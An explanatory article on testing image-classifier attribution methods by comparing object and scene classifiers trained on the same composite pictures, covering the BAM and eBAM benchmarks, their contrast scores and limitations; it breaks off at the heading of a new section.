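# Comparing classifiers that predict a concept with classifiers for which the same concept is a confounder

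## What it means for a concept to matter more to one classifier than to another

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures, so the labels determine what the network has to detect. For example, a picture of a dog in a bamboo forest may be labeled "dog" in one training set and "bamboo forest" in another. A network trained on object labels has to detect the dog, while for a network trained on scene labels the dog is incidental, or even a nuisance, since it hides some of the bamboo.

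Such pairs of networks help researchers test the many methods that estimate which parts of an input a prediction depended on. These methods are hard to check because nobody knows the true answer for a network with millions of connections. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) proposed testing them on relative importance instead. An experimenter can make a dog more important to one network than to another, then check whether a method detects the difference, without knowing how important the dog is to either network in absolute terms. Yang and Kim did this by pasting objects into photographs of scenes. Other researchers have run comparable experiments with watermarks, colours, grammar and the race or age of patients.

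### The roles of a concept

In this field, a concept is any property of an input that people can name, such as an object, a colour or the tense of a verb. The target is the concept the classifier has to predict. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "confounder" to mean another concept that correlates with the label in the training data, so that a network can use it to predict the label.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the classification of birds as landbirds or waterbirds as its running example. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can do well in training by detecting water, but it then fails on a landbird photographed at a lake. The survey calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended solution. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its output on such a correlation.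 Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the network receives only pictures and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

Which correlation is spurious depends on the task. In a habitat classifier, according to the survey, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. In statistics, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, that is, when changing one variable would not change the other. Such a correlation need not be accidental. Tides and the brightness of the night, for example, vary together because both follow the phase of the moon, and the relationship is stable enough to be useful. The correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is similar. A correlation with a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird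 pictures is less stable, because it comes from how someone collected the data and may be absent from the next collection.

A common feature is a concept that recurs across classes. Suppose there are ten scene classes. If dogs appear in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other class, seeing a dog identifies the label. If they appear in every picture of five classes and in none of the others, seeing a dog halves the number of candidates. If they appear in every picture of all ten classes, seeing a dog gives no information about the label. The same is true when many kinds of object each occur equally often in every scene class.

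Such an evenly spread object is not a confounder in the statistical sense, though the literature often calls it one too. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) describe the traditional conception of a confounder as a variable that precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among cases with the same exposure. They reject this conception as too broad, because adjusting for some variables that satisfy it introduces bias. They instead define a confounder as a member of some minimal set of variables such that adjusting for the set removes the bias from an estimated effect. An object that occurs equally often in every scene class meets neither definition, because it has no association with the scene or the label and creates no bias for an adjustment to remove.

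*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the waterbird example a causal reading, in which the confounder is the bird's own characteristics because they cause both its habitat and its label. The paper recommends the word "shortcut" for what most machine-learning papers call a confounder. The looser usage is too common to avoid, but a concept should at least be associated with the label to be called a confounder.

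A network can use a concept that is not associated with the label. A suppressor, for instance, is a variable that is unrelated to the label but helps a model cancel noise in another variable. A concept's role in the training data therefore does not determine how a trained network uses it.

### Reliance, encoding and attribution

Reliance is the change in a model's output when the concept changes and all else stays fixed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, write it with the do-operator, the notation in causal inference for an intervention as opposed to an observation. For a network f, an image I and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the effect is

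E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E stands for the average over images. They imagine a training set in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. If someone edits the cars out of the bicycle pictures and the network's score for "bicycle" hardly moves, the network does not rely on cars, however strong the correlation. The definition needs concepts that can change one at a time, which mutually exclusive concepts cannot. It also averages signed differences, so a concept that raises the score on half the pictures and lowers it equally on the other half has an effect of zero.

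Experimenters often test how much a concept matters to a classifier by removing it from the picture and measuring the fall in accuracy or confidence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that the altered picture can look unnatural. The score may then drop only because the classifier was never trained on anything like it.

A network encodes a concept when its activations, the values its internal units take for a given input, contain information about that concept, whether or not the output depends on it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined language models that fail at counting the letters in a word. Small classifiers trained on the models' activations recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. Accuracy fell below 80% at the last position of the prompt, which the model uses to predict the next token.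 The models encoded much of the information about the count but failed to carry it through to the answer.

Attribution is the credit that a procedure assigns to each part of an input. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as a list of numbers, each giving one input feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input, such as a black image. Attributions are estimates, and different procedures produce different ones.

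Two invented networks, small enough to work through by hand, show how much these quantities can differ. Let b be 1 if a picture contains bamboo and 0 otherwise. Let d be 2 if it contains a dog and 0 otherwise. ReLU(z), a standard unit in neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

scene score = ReLU(b + d) − ReLU(d)

object score = 1 − ReLU(1 − d)

Both scores are 1 for the dog in the bamboo forest. Removing the dog leaves the scene score at 1 but lowers the object score to 0, so the scene network does not rely on the dog and the object network relies only on the dog. However, a test of encoding would find no difference between the networks, because both encode the dog perfectly. In the scene network, the unit ReLU(d) equals 2 with a dog and 0 without one. In the object network, the unit ReLU(1 − d) equals 0 with a dog and 1 without one.

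### How attribution methods work

Gradient saliency is the simplest of the common methods. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of each weight indicates how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given picture, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes them all, and the saliency map shows their absolute values. For the invented object network, the derivative with respect to d is 0 at d = 2, because the unit ReLU(1 − d) is off and making the dog slightly fainter would not change the score. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to show that the gradient can be zero for the only input that matters.

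Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The attribution to feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

and the attributions sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′. From an empty picture (b = 0, d = 0) to the dog in the bamboo forest, the object network's gradient for the dog is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so the dog receives 2 × ½ = 1. The scene network's gradient for the dog is 0 all the way. Both answers match the reliance. Real pictures are less kind to the method, since any pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero, and with a black baseline that includes the black pixels of a black dog.

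*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the method masks out every unit that has a negative activation in the forward pass or a negative contribution in the backward pass. This makes the maps look cleaner. In the scene network, however, the dog affects the score through two routes that cancel, a positive one through ReLU(b + d) and a negative one through ReLU(d). Guided backpropagation removes the negative route and gives the dog a score of 1, the same as the bamboo.

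| Quantity for the dog | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (fall in score on removal) | 0 | 1 |
| Encoding (detectable from a single unit) | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the two networks by their gradients would suggest that the dog matters equally to both, and guided backpropagation would rank them in the wrong order.

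Two more methods recur in the experiments. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients of a class score with respect to the last convolutional layer, where each unit still corresponds to a region of the picture. It averages the gradient over each of that layer's feature maps, sums the maps weighted by these averages, and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarser heat map than a pixel-level method produces. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), by Bach, Binder and colleagues, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output score backwards layer by layer. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the relevance values in every layer add up to the original score, and that an input can count for or against the class.

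Sundararajan and colleagues object to layer-wise relevance propagation because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Guided backpropagation has the same defect. The scene score above equals b for every picture, so a network with the single unit ReLU(b) would behave identically, but guided backpropagation would give the dog an attribution of 0 there instead of 1. This is a serious problem when comparing models, because a difference in attribution may reflect only how the two networks are wired.

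In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways, and that some have proved insensitive to the model's parameters. They consider the methods useful for triage and debugging, but insufficient on their own to explain the model's internal computation.

### Concept activation vectors and probes

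Attribution methods score pixels, and a score for a concept then requires some further step, such as averaging over the pixels that the dog covers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, work with concepts directly. To ask whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they collect pictures of striped things and random other pictures, run both groups through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate the groups by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the groups. For each zebra picture x they compute S(x), the derivative of the zebra score along that direction. The score of the method, known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), is a proportion:

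TCAV score = (number of pictures in the class with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of pictures in the class).

Any random set of pictures would also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random examples, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score counts only the sign of S(x), so it does not measure the size of an effect. It also depends heavily on the example pictures. In the scene network, if the concept vector is taken for simplicity to be the difference between the two groups' average activations, the vector for "dog" is (2, 2) when bamboo is equally frequent in pictures with and without a dog. The derivative of the scene score along that vector is 0. When every dog picture contains bamboo and none of the others do, the vector becomes (3, 2). The derivative is then positive for every picture, so the TCAV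 score is 1 even though the network does not rely on the concept at all.

A linear probe begins in the same way, with a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's activations, but the reported result is the classifier's accuracy. High accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, describes a control in which the experimenter trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and more flexible ones badly, which suggests that the flexible ones partly memorise the labels. Probes also recover a good deal of information from networks with random weights, so an accuracy of, say, 88% means little without a comparison.

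Belinkov's main objection is that a probe's accuracy cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, because the two are trained separately and the network's own task plays no part in the probe's accuracy. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it is causally used. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses, and add that low accuracy does not prove a concept is absent.

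Amnesic probing tries to test whether a network relies on a concept it encodes, by removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how much performance drops. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance proves little, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere, and that the removal may damage other concepts. In the scene network, for example, a probe could detect the dog perfectly from the unit ReLU(d) alone. But setting that unit to zero changes the scene score to ReLU(b + d), which is 3 for a dog in bamboo and 2 for a dog without bamboo, so the removal makes the score depend on the dog when it didn't before.

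### Two designs for the comparison

In the strict design, two networks train on identical images with different sets of labels, as with the dog and the bamboo forest, so a difference between the networks cannot come from the images. However, the design covers only the extremes of how much a concept can matter. The dog is the whole task for one network and carries no information for the other. A removal test on the object network also has a nearly certain result, because the network cannot correctly identify a dog that has been removed from the image.

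The looser design keeps the task and the kind of input fixed and varies how strongly the concept correlates with the label. Kim and colleagues ran an early experiment of this sort with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image. In one training set the caption always named the right class. In the others, a random word replaced the correct caption with some fixed probability, such as 30%. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and tested them on pictures without captions. The design allows many intermediate levels of correlation, but the training pictures differ from one network to the next, and a stronger link between concept and label does not ensure that a network uses it. For cabs, all four networks depended more on the picture than on the caption, even when the caption was always right in training. For cucumbers, accuracy without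 captions rose with the noise, a sign that the networks trained on more reliable captions had relied on them. The experimenter therefore has to measure reliance separately rather than infer it from how the data were made.

TCAV scores followed the removal test closely in this experiment. People did much worse when they judged from saliency maps. Kim and colleagues showed maps from two of the networks to 50 people, who identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result dates from 2017 and covers only two kinds of map, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient.

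Both designs require the experimenter to examine the trained networks on the same labelled examples, called the auditing dataset. If each network were tested only on pictures like those in its own training set, a difference in scores could come from the pictures. But the experimenter must fit concept vectors and probes separately for each network, because a direction that represents "dog" in one has no fixed counterpart in another. Barez and colleagues describe the same difficulty in model diffing, the search for internal differences between two models, often a language model before and after further training. Further training can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and current methods may then report the old feature as new. Barez and colleagues advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

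## Object and scene classifiers trained on the same images

Yang and Kim used the strict design, in which the same pictures have two sets of labels, in their benchmark BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods). BAM consists of composite pictures, classifiers trained on them, and three scores for judging attribution methods. The objects come from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with the objects outlined, and the backgrounds come from MiniPlaces, a collection of scene photographs. There are ten kinds of object, including backpacks, birds and dogs, and ten kinds of scene, including bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields. Yang and Kim rescaled each object to between a third and a half the size of the scene picture and pasted it at a random position. They made 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 object-scene pairs, or 100,000 in total.

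Because every pair of object and scene is equally common, knowing one does not help predict the other. To keep the pairs balanced, scene photographs that already contained one of the ten objects were discarded. Otherwise, backpacks would have been more common in bedrooms than in corn fields, because some of the bedroom photographs would already have contained one.

*BAM*, the software release that accompanies Yang and Kim (2019), supplies the same pictures twice, once with object labels and once with scene labels, divided into 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. Yang and Kim trained one classifier on each set of labels. Both are ResNet-50 networks, a standard 50-layer design, and both started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Any difference between the two must therefore come from the labels or the randomness of training. ImageNet includes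 many breeds of dog, so the scene classifier probably started out able to recognise dogs and may still encode them, even though they don't help it predict the scene labels.

### Relative and absolute importance

Nobody knows what score a good attribution method should give the dog in either classifier. In the scene classifier, the dog hides part of the scene, and the network may respond to its outline or colour in ways that rarely change the predicted class. Requiring a score of zero there would be simpler, but it could be wrong. In the object classifier, the network might tell dogs from the nine other kinds of object by their ears, in which case most of the dog's pixels don't matter.

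The experimenter knows which classifier should depend more on the dog. Yang and Kim first consider a grey square pasted into every training picture of every class. The square should matter less to the prediction than the piece of scene it covers, because it is there whatever the label is. The same should hold for a dog pasted into every picture, provided that the scenes contain no other dogs. In the object classifier, however, the dog is all that separates a "dog" picture from a "bird" picture. A method that assigns the dog more importance in the scene classifier than in the object classifier is almost certainly wrong, whatever the true amounts are.

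Yang and Kim's claims became more modest as the work went on. In the title of *BIM*, an early version of the benchmark, Yang and Kim (2019) promised evaluation "with Ground Truth". They replaced this phrase with "relative feature importance" in the later title.

Researchers can know absolute importance if they write the model themselves. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models defined by explicit formulas, along with the correct attribution for each input relative to a baseline, normally zero. These models did not learn from photographs, so a method that handles them correctly might still fail on a network that did.

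BAM also avoids some weaknesses of the usual test of attribution methods, in which the experimenter deletes the pixels that a method scores highest and measures the fall in accuracy. The altered pictures look unnatural. Retraining on them removes this problem but produces a different network from the one under study. Yang and Kim add that the deletion test assumes there is only one set of important pixels. That assumption fails if, for example, a network can recognise a dog equally well from its head or from its legs.

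### The removal tests

A scene classifier could in principle rely on objects even if they carry no information about the scene. To check whether the object classifier relied on them more, as expected, Yang and Kim tested both classifiers on the original scenes without objects and on the objects against plain grey.

| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene together | 91.1% | 94.0% |
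| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object only, on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and the two figures close to 10% were inevitable. The figures of 95.5% and 93.1% are more informative because they show that each classifier works without the other's target, and slightly better than with it. With 10,000 test pictures, the sampling error in each figure is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the gains of 1.5 and 2 points are probably real for these two networks. With only one network per label set, it is hard to say how much the gains would vary between training runs.

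The object classifier was tested on altered pictures with grey backgrounds, and the scene classifier on altered pictures without a pasted object. Neither network was trained on such pictures, but accuracy still rose, so unfamiliarity can't explain the result.

Removing the dog also restores the bamboo behind it, so the scene classifier's gain may have come from the extra bamboo or from the dog no longer interfering with the prediction. Yang and Kim don't need to separate these causes, only to show that the object's pixels help the scene classifier less than the pixels they cover.

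Accuracy is a coarse measure here, because an object can change the classifier's confidence without changing the predicted class. Yang and Kim therefore also counted how often confidence increased after the removal, but their paper gives two different figures for the scene classifier. According to the text, removing the object raised confidence in 86.7% of the correctly classified pictures and left it roughly the same in the rest. In the table, 86.7% is the object classifier's figure for removing the scene, and the scene classifier's figure is 79.5%. The table is probably right, because it lists each percentage directly below the accuracies for the same classifier, and misreading the column would explain the figure in the text. Confidence rose in a clear majority of pictures either way, but by the table's figure it did not rise in about a fifth of them, and one of the benchmark's scores is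 based on the assumption that the object matters less than the scene behind it in every picture.

### The model contrast score

To turn pixel scores into a score for a whole object, Yang and Kim scale each map to run from 0 to 1 and average it over the pixels that the object covers. Let e(f, x) be the map for classifier f and picture x, and let I be a mask that equals 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The object's average attribution in that picture is

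g(f, x) = Σ [e(f, x) × I] ÷ Σ I,

where both sums run over all pixels. The average of g(f, x) over the correctly classified pictures is the concept attribution, G(f). Misclassified pictures don't count, because the classifier's errors would otherwise affect the assessment of the attribution method. The model contrast score (MCS) is the difference

MCS = G(f₁) − G(f₂),

where f₁ is the classifier that needs the concept more, in this case the object classifier, and f₂ is the scene classifier.

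Suppose a dog covers four pixels, and a method assigns them 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in the object classifier, for an average of 0.7. If the dog in another picture averages 0.5, the concept attribution is the average over the two pictures, 0.6. If the same two dogs average 0.3 and 0.1 in the scene classifier, its concept attribution is 0.2, and the MCS is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

The subtraction reveals which methods look good only because they assign little importance to the dog in either classifier. The next table compares the method just described with two other hypothetical ones.

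| Invented method | Dog in the object classifier | Dog in the scene classifier | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, blurry map | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Faint, sharp map | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Zero for every pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A method that scores everything zero would rank first on a test that measured only how little credit the dog gets in the scene classifier, but it comes last on MCS. A method that traces the outline of every object regardless of the classifier would do no better, since its average score for the dog would be the same in both classifiers.

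Yang and Kim also argue that comparing concept attributions directly would be unfair because different methods can work on different scales. Subtraction does not remove this difference in scale. The faint method assigns the dog six times as much attribution in the object classifier as in the scene classifier, and the bright method assigns it only three times as much. Yet the bright method's MCS is four times as high.

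### How the methods ranked

Yang and Kim computed the MCS over 10,000 pictures. TCAV ranked first, followed closely by Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture, came third, ahead of the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The bars in the published charts are labelled only with standard deviations, so the ranking is more useful than the gaps between scores. The ranking was similar when Yang and Kim varied the number of scene classes that contained a dog, and the score remained stable when they changed the size and position of the objects.

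TCAV's first place is hard to interpret, because its score is a proportion of pictures rather than an average over pixels. A proportion can easily be close to 1, but a pixel map seldom averages that high over a whole dog, so TCAV can produce larger differences. The concept activation vector for "dog" may also partly represent pasted objects in general, because Yang and Kim learned it from 100 pictures with a pasted dog and 100 with no pasted object. They computed the TCAV score at several layers, dropped the layers where it failed a significance test at the 0.01 level, and averaged the scores from the rest.

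MCS can also be positive because a method's maps are brighter overall for one classifier than for the other. As a baseline, Yang and Kim repeated the calculation with a random mask in place of the object's. If the brightness of a random region differs between the classifiers as much as the object's does, the score has little to do with the object. The baseline is imperfect because the pasted objects are large, so a random region will often include part of one. For TCAV, they used random concept vectors as the baseline.

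Guided backpropagation tended to give the object similar attributions even when the object's importance changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in all of its maps. The cause may be the same as in the invented scene network, where the method attributed part of the score to a dog that had no effect on it.

### Comparing two pictures in one classifier

The input dependence rate (IDR) needs only the scene classifier. It compares a picture with and without a pasted object. Since the object should matter less than the scene it covers, a good method should give that region less credit when the object is there. The IDR is the percentage of correctly classified pictures in which the region gets less credit with the object than without it. If a region gets 0.2 with the dog and 0.5 with the bamboo, the picture counts as a success. If it gets 0.6 with the dog instead, the picture counts as a false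 positive. Random regions succeed about 50% of the time.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest IDRs. TCAV has no IDR because it scores a whole class rather than a region of one picture. Yang and Kim point out that the gradient also takes the least computation of the methods, since many of the others compute it as a first step. But the gradient did badly on MCS. In the scene classifier, it usually assigns less importance to the dog than to the bamboo, but the dog's importance on a scale from 0 to 1 barely changes between the two classifiers.

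The confidence figures suggest that 100% is the wrong target for IDR. If removing the object raises confidence in only about 80% of pictures, a perfectly accurate method might score below 100%. A method that always ranked the original background above a pasted object would score 100% without being accurate.

The input independence rate (IIR) can be computed for any classifier and any picture. Yang and Kim started from a dog-shaped patch and adjusted its pixels until adding it to a scene hardly changed the classifier's outputs. In one example the outputs changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9, and the patch still looked like a dog. The IIR is the percentage of pictures in which the patch changes the region's attribution by less than 10%, a threshold they chose by eye. Grad-CAM and the gradient did comparatively well. With most other attribution methods, the region's attribution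 was much higher with the patch than without it in over 80% of pictures. Yang and Kim think that integrated gradients and other methods that multiply by the pixel values are particularly prone to this because the patch is so visible.

These failures may be less serious than they look. Parts of a patch can affect a class score even when the whole patch leaves the output unchanged, since half of it might raise the score while the other half lowers it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only the positive attributions, so a method with correct attributions for both halves would appear to be wrong.

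### Problems with the contrast score

Scaling each map separately removes information that matters when comparing classifiers. Suppose a method gives the dog a raw score of 2 in both classifiers. In the object classifier, nothing scores higher, so the dog gets 1 after scaling. In the scene classifier, the bamboo has a raw score of 10, so the dog gets 0.2. The MCS is 0.8, even though the dog's raw scores are equal.

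Scaling can also hide a difference. If the dog and the bamboo both have raw scores of 0.02 in the scene classifier, the dog again gets 1, and the MCS is 0 despite a hundredfold difference in the raw scores. The MCS therefore measures how much the object stands out within each map, which is related to, but not the same as, how much the classifier relies on it.

Unscaled maps would not be much better, because multiplying all of a classifier's raw outputs by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes its gradients ten times as large. Some adjustment is necessary, and researchers should at least say which one they used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist that starts with what counts as a feature, how the researchers grouped features, and how they transformed the map for display. It warns that attributions over pixels, larger patches and whole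 variables are not directly comparable unless researchers state the grouping. In BAM, the group is the whole object. For some methods, Yang and Kim also averaged over colour channels and capped extreme values at the 99th percentile before scaling. Any of these steps could change the MCS.

A high score also doesn't prove that a map is correct. A program could read the predicted class without examining the network, then highlight the object if the class is a kind of object and the background if it is a kind of scene. Its MCS would be 1, the highest possible, and its IDR would be 100%. So a large contrast shows that a method's maps depend on what the classifier predicts, but the maps could still be wrong about how the classifier reaches that prediction.

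Averaging over the whole object also favours blurry maps. Suppose the object classifier recognises dogs only by their heads, and the head makes up a fifth of the dog. A perfectly accurate map would give the head 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.2. A map that gives the whole dog 0.8 is wrong about most of it but scores four times as high, assuming both maps give the dog 0 in the scene classifier.

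*Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) criticised BAM soon after it appeared, along with other benchmarks that use specially constructed datasets, such as pictures with an irrelevant object added. It argued that assessing a network's accuracy is different from assessing whether a map reflects the network objectively. This objection is serious for experimenters who assume without testing that the network ignores the added object. It is weaker against Yang and Kim, who ran removal tests, but those tests concern the object as a whole and can't establish whether a map has scored individual pixels correctly.

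Yang and Kim describe BAM as an inexpensive check to run before studies with human participants. They expect a method that fails on pasted objects to fail on harder pictures too, but they don't guarantee that a method that passes will be right about natural photographs. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) give some reason for that caution in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. They built synthetic tests in which they knew the model's reasoning and could control its complexity, and they found significant limitations in existing methods.

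### The larger version, eBAM

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, thought that ten objects and ten scenes were too few to support general conclusions, so they set out to use all 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO and all 100 kinds of scene in MiniPlaces. Many of the extracted objects were unrecognisable fragments. Li and colleagues therefore placed each object on a black background, ran an object detector on it, and kept it only if the detector classified it correctly with more than 50% confidence. They then dropped every kind of object with fewer than 500 examples. This left 53 kinds of object and all 100 kinds of scene, or 5,300 pairs, with 2,646,328 pictures for training and 378,830 for evaluation.

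They trained object and scene classifiers with two architectures, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16. They compared five methods that use a backward pass and left out methods that repeatedly alter the picture, because those would have taken too long on so many images. Four of the five were also in BAM. The fifth, contrastive excitation backpropagation, passes credit backwards through positive connections only and subtracts the map for "not this class" from the map for the class.

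| Method | Network | Object classifier | Scene classifier | MCS | MCR | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ResNet-50 | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.310 | 0.5% |
| Guided backpropagation | ResNet-50 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.301 | 20.1% |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.285 | 11.2% |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 0.205 | 9.0% |
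| Contrastive excitation | ResNet-50 | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 0.653 | 20.3% |
| Gradient | VGG16 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.666 | 0.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | VGG16 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.630 | 2.7% |
| Integrated gradients | VGG16 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.633 | 12.4% |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.436 | 0.114 | 0.320 | 0.693 | 19.6% |
| Contrastive excitation | VGG16 | 0.261 | 0.030 | 0.231 | 0.774 | 28.3% |

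The two columns named after classifiers show the object's concept attribution in each classifier. On average, all five methods correctly gave the object a higher attribution in the object classifier than in the scene classifier, with both architectures.

Grad-CAM has the highest MCS mainly because its maps are bright. With ResNet-50, it gave the object an attribution of 0.261 in the scene classifier, which can classify the scene without the object. That is almost three times what the gradient gave the object in the object classifier, where the object is the target. Dividing the two concept attributions instead of subtracting them changes the order of the methods. The object's attribution is about 12 times as high in the object classifier as in the scene classifier under contrastive excitation, nearly 5 times under the gradient, and only about 3 times under Grad-CAM.

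Li and colleagues also considered Grad-CAM's advantage unfair and introduced the model contrast ratio (MCR). For each picture, it takes the share of the object classifier's map total that falls on the object, subtracts the same share for the scene classifier's map, and averages the difference over the correctly classified pictures. Doubling every value in a map leaves the MCR unchanged. (The printed formula has the object classifier in both terms, which would always give zero, but the intended formula is clear from the accompanying explanation.) Contrastive excitation came first on this measure with both architectures. Grad-CAM came last with ResNet-50 and second with VGG16.

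Li and colleagues attribute that jump to resolution. Grad-CAM's map is a 7 by 7 grid in ResNet-50 and a 14 by 14 grid in VGG16, so more of the credit falls outside the object with ResNet-50. Resolution is probably part of the explanation, but something else about the two networks must matter as well, because the MCR of the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients also roughly doubled with VGG16, and those methods produce maps at the image's full resolution in both networks.

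The last column is 100% minus the IDR, or how often a method gave the object more credit than the scene it covered, so lower is better. This mistake occurred in about 1 picture in 200 with the gradient, which agrees with its good result in BAM. It was most common with contrastive excitation, which had the best MCR. Li and colleagues say Grad-CAM did worse with ResNet-50 than in BAM, where it did about as well as the gradient. Its 9.0% with ResNet-50 was still second best of the five methods, but it ranked worse with VGG16.

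Rankings also changed when Li and colleagues varied only the settings and kept the architecture and measure the same. They doubt that a ranking found on BAM or eBAM will hold for other data. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) supports this doubt, finding that results on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another. It also found that different measures seem to capture different properties of a map.

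### Later tests and related designs

Grad-CAM may have done well in 2019 partly because it stops at the last convolutional layer, while the plain gradient goes back to the pixels. Rao (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, evaluated methods at several layers and found that apparent differences between some of them effectively vanished in a fair comparison. Smoothing the maps afterwards also helped some methods locate objects better.

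More recent results are less favourable to Grad-CAM. *Learn to Rank* (2026) includes deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels in order of their attribution and measure how the classifier's score changes. In one comparison, Grad-CAM scored 0.254 on deletion, where lower is better, and integrated gradients scored 0.156. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.456 and integrated gradients 0.506. Li and colleagues found the opposite order in a 2020 insertion test, with Grad-CAM near the top and integrated gradients near the bottom. These tests use the unnatural, partly erased pictures that BAM was meant to avoid, so they aren't enough to overturn its 2019 ranking, but that ranking is a poor guide to which method to use now.

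Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, used the BAM pictures to test a network that produces a heat map with each prediction. They trained it once on the object labels and once on the scene labels, then compared its maps with those of other methods by eye. On an unaltered picture, most methods highlighted the object for the object classifier and the scene for the scene classifier. Wang and Wang judged their own maps to be better on rotated or shifted pictures. They did not report an MCS, so their comparison adds little to the ranking. BAM is also harder to reuse today because its ready-built software package is for Python 2, which the language's developers stopped supporting in 2020.

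*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) applies a similar design to new pictures, pasting filled and empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods with coarse maps. The paper treats the outline of the shape as the correct map, on the ground that the background clearly does not predict the class. This assumes more than Yang and Kim did, because a network could recognise a triangle from one corner without using the whole shape.

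*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) is closer to BAM in construction, but it tests classifiers rather than attribution methods. It crosses eight kinds of object from MSCOCO, such as cars, dogs and trains, with eight kinds of background, such as snow, grass and concrete wall. Every object appears at one fixed size, so only the background varies, and the paper includes a version on plain grey for comparison. It uses half of the classifiers to select the hardest pairing and the other half to evaluate it. A hard pairing carries over to other classifiers and images. BAM's object classifier did well on grey after training on images in which every object appeared equally often in every scene. Ordinary photographs rarely have that balance, so a classifier trained on them is more likely to use the background.

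## Scene classifiers trained with a dog in one to ten of the ten classes

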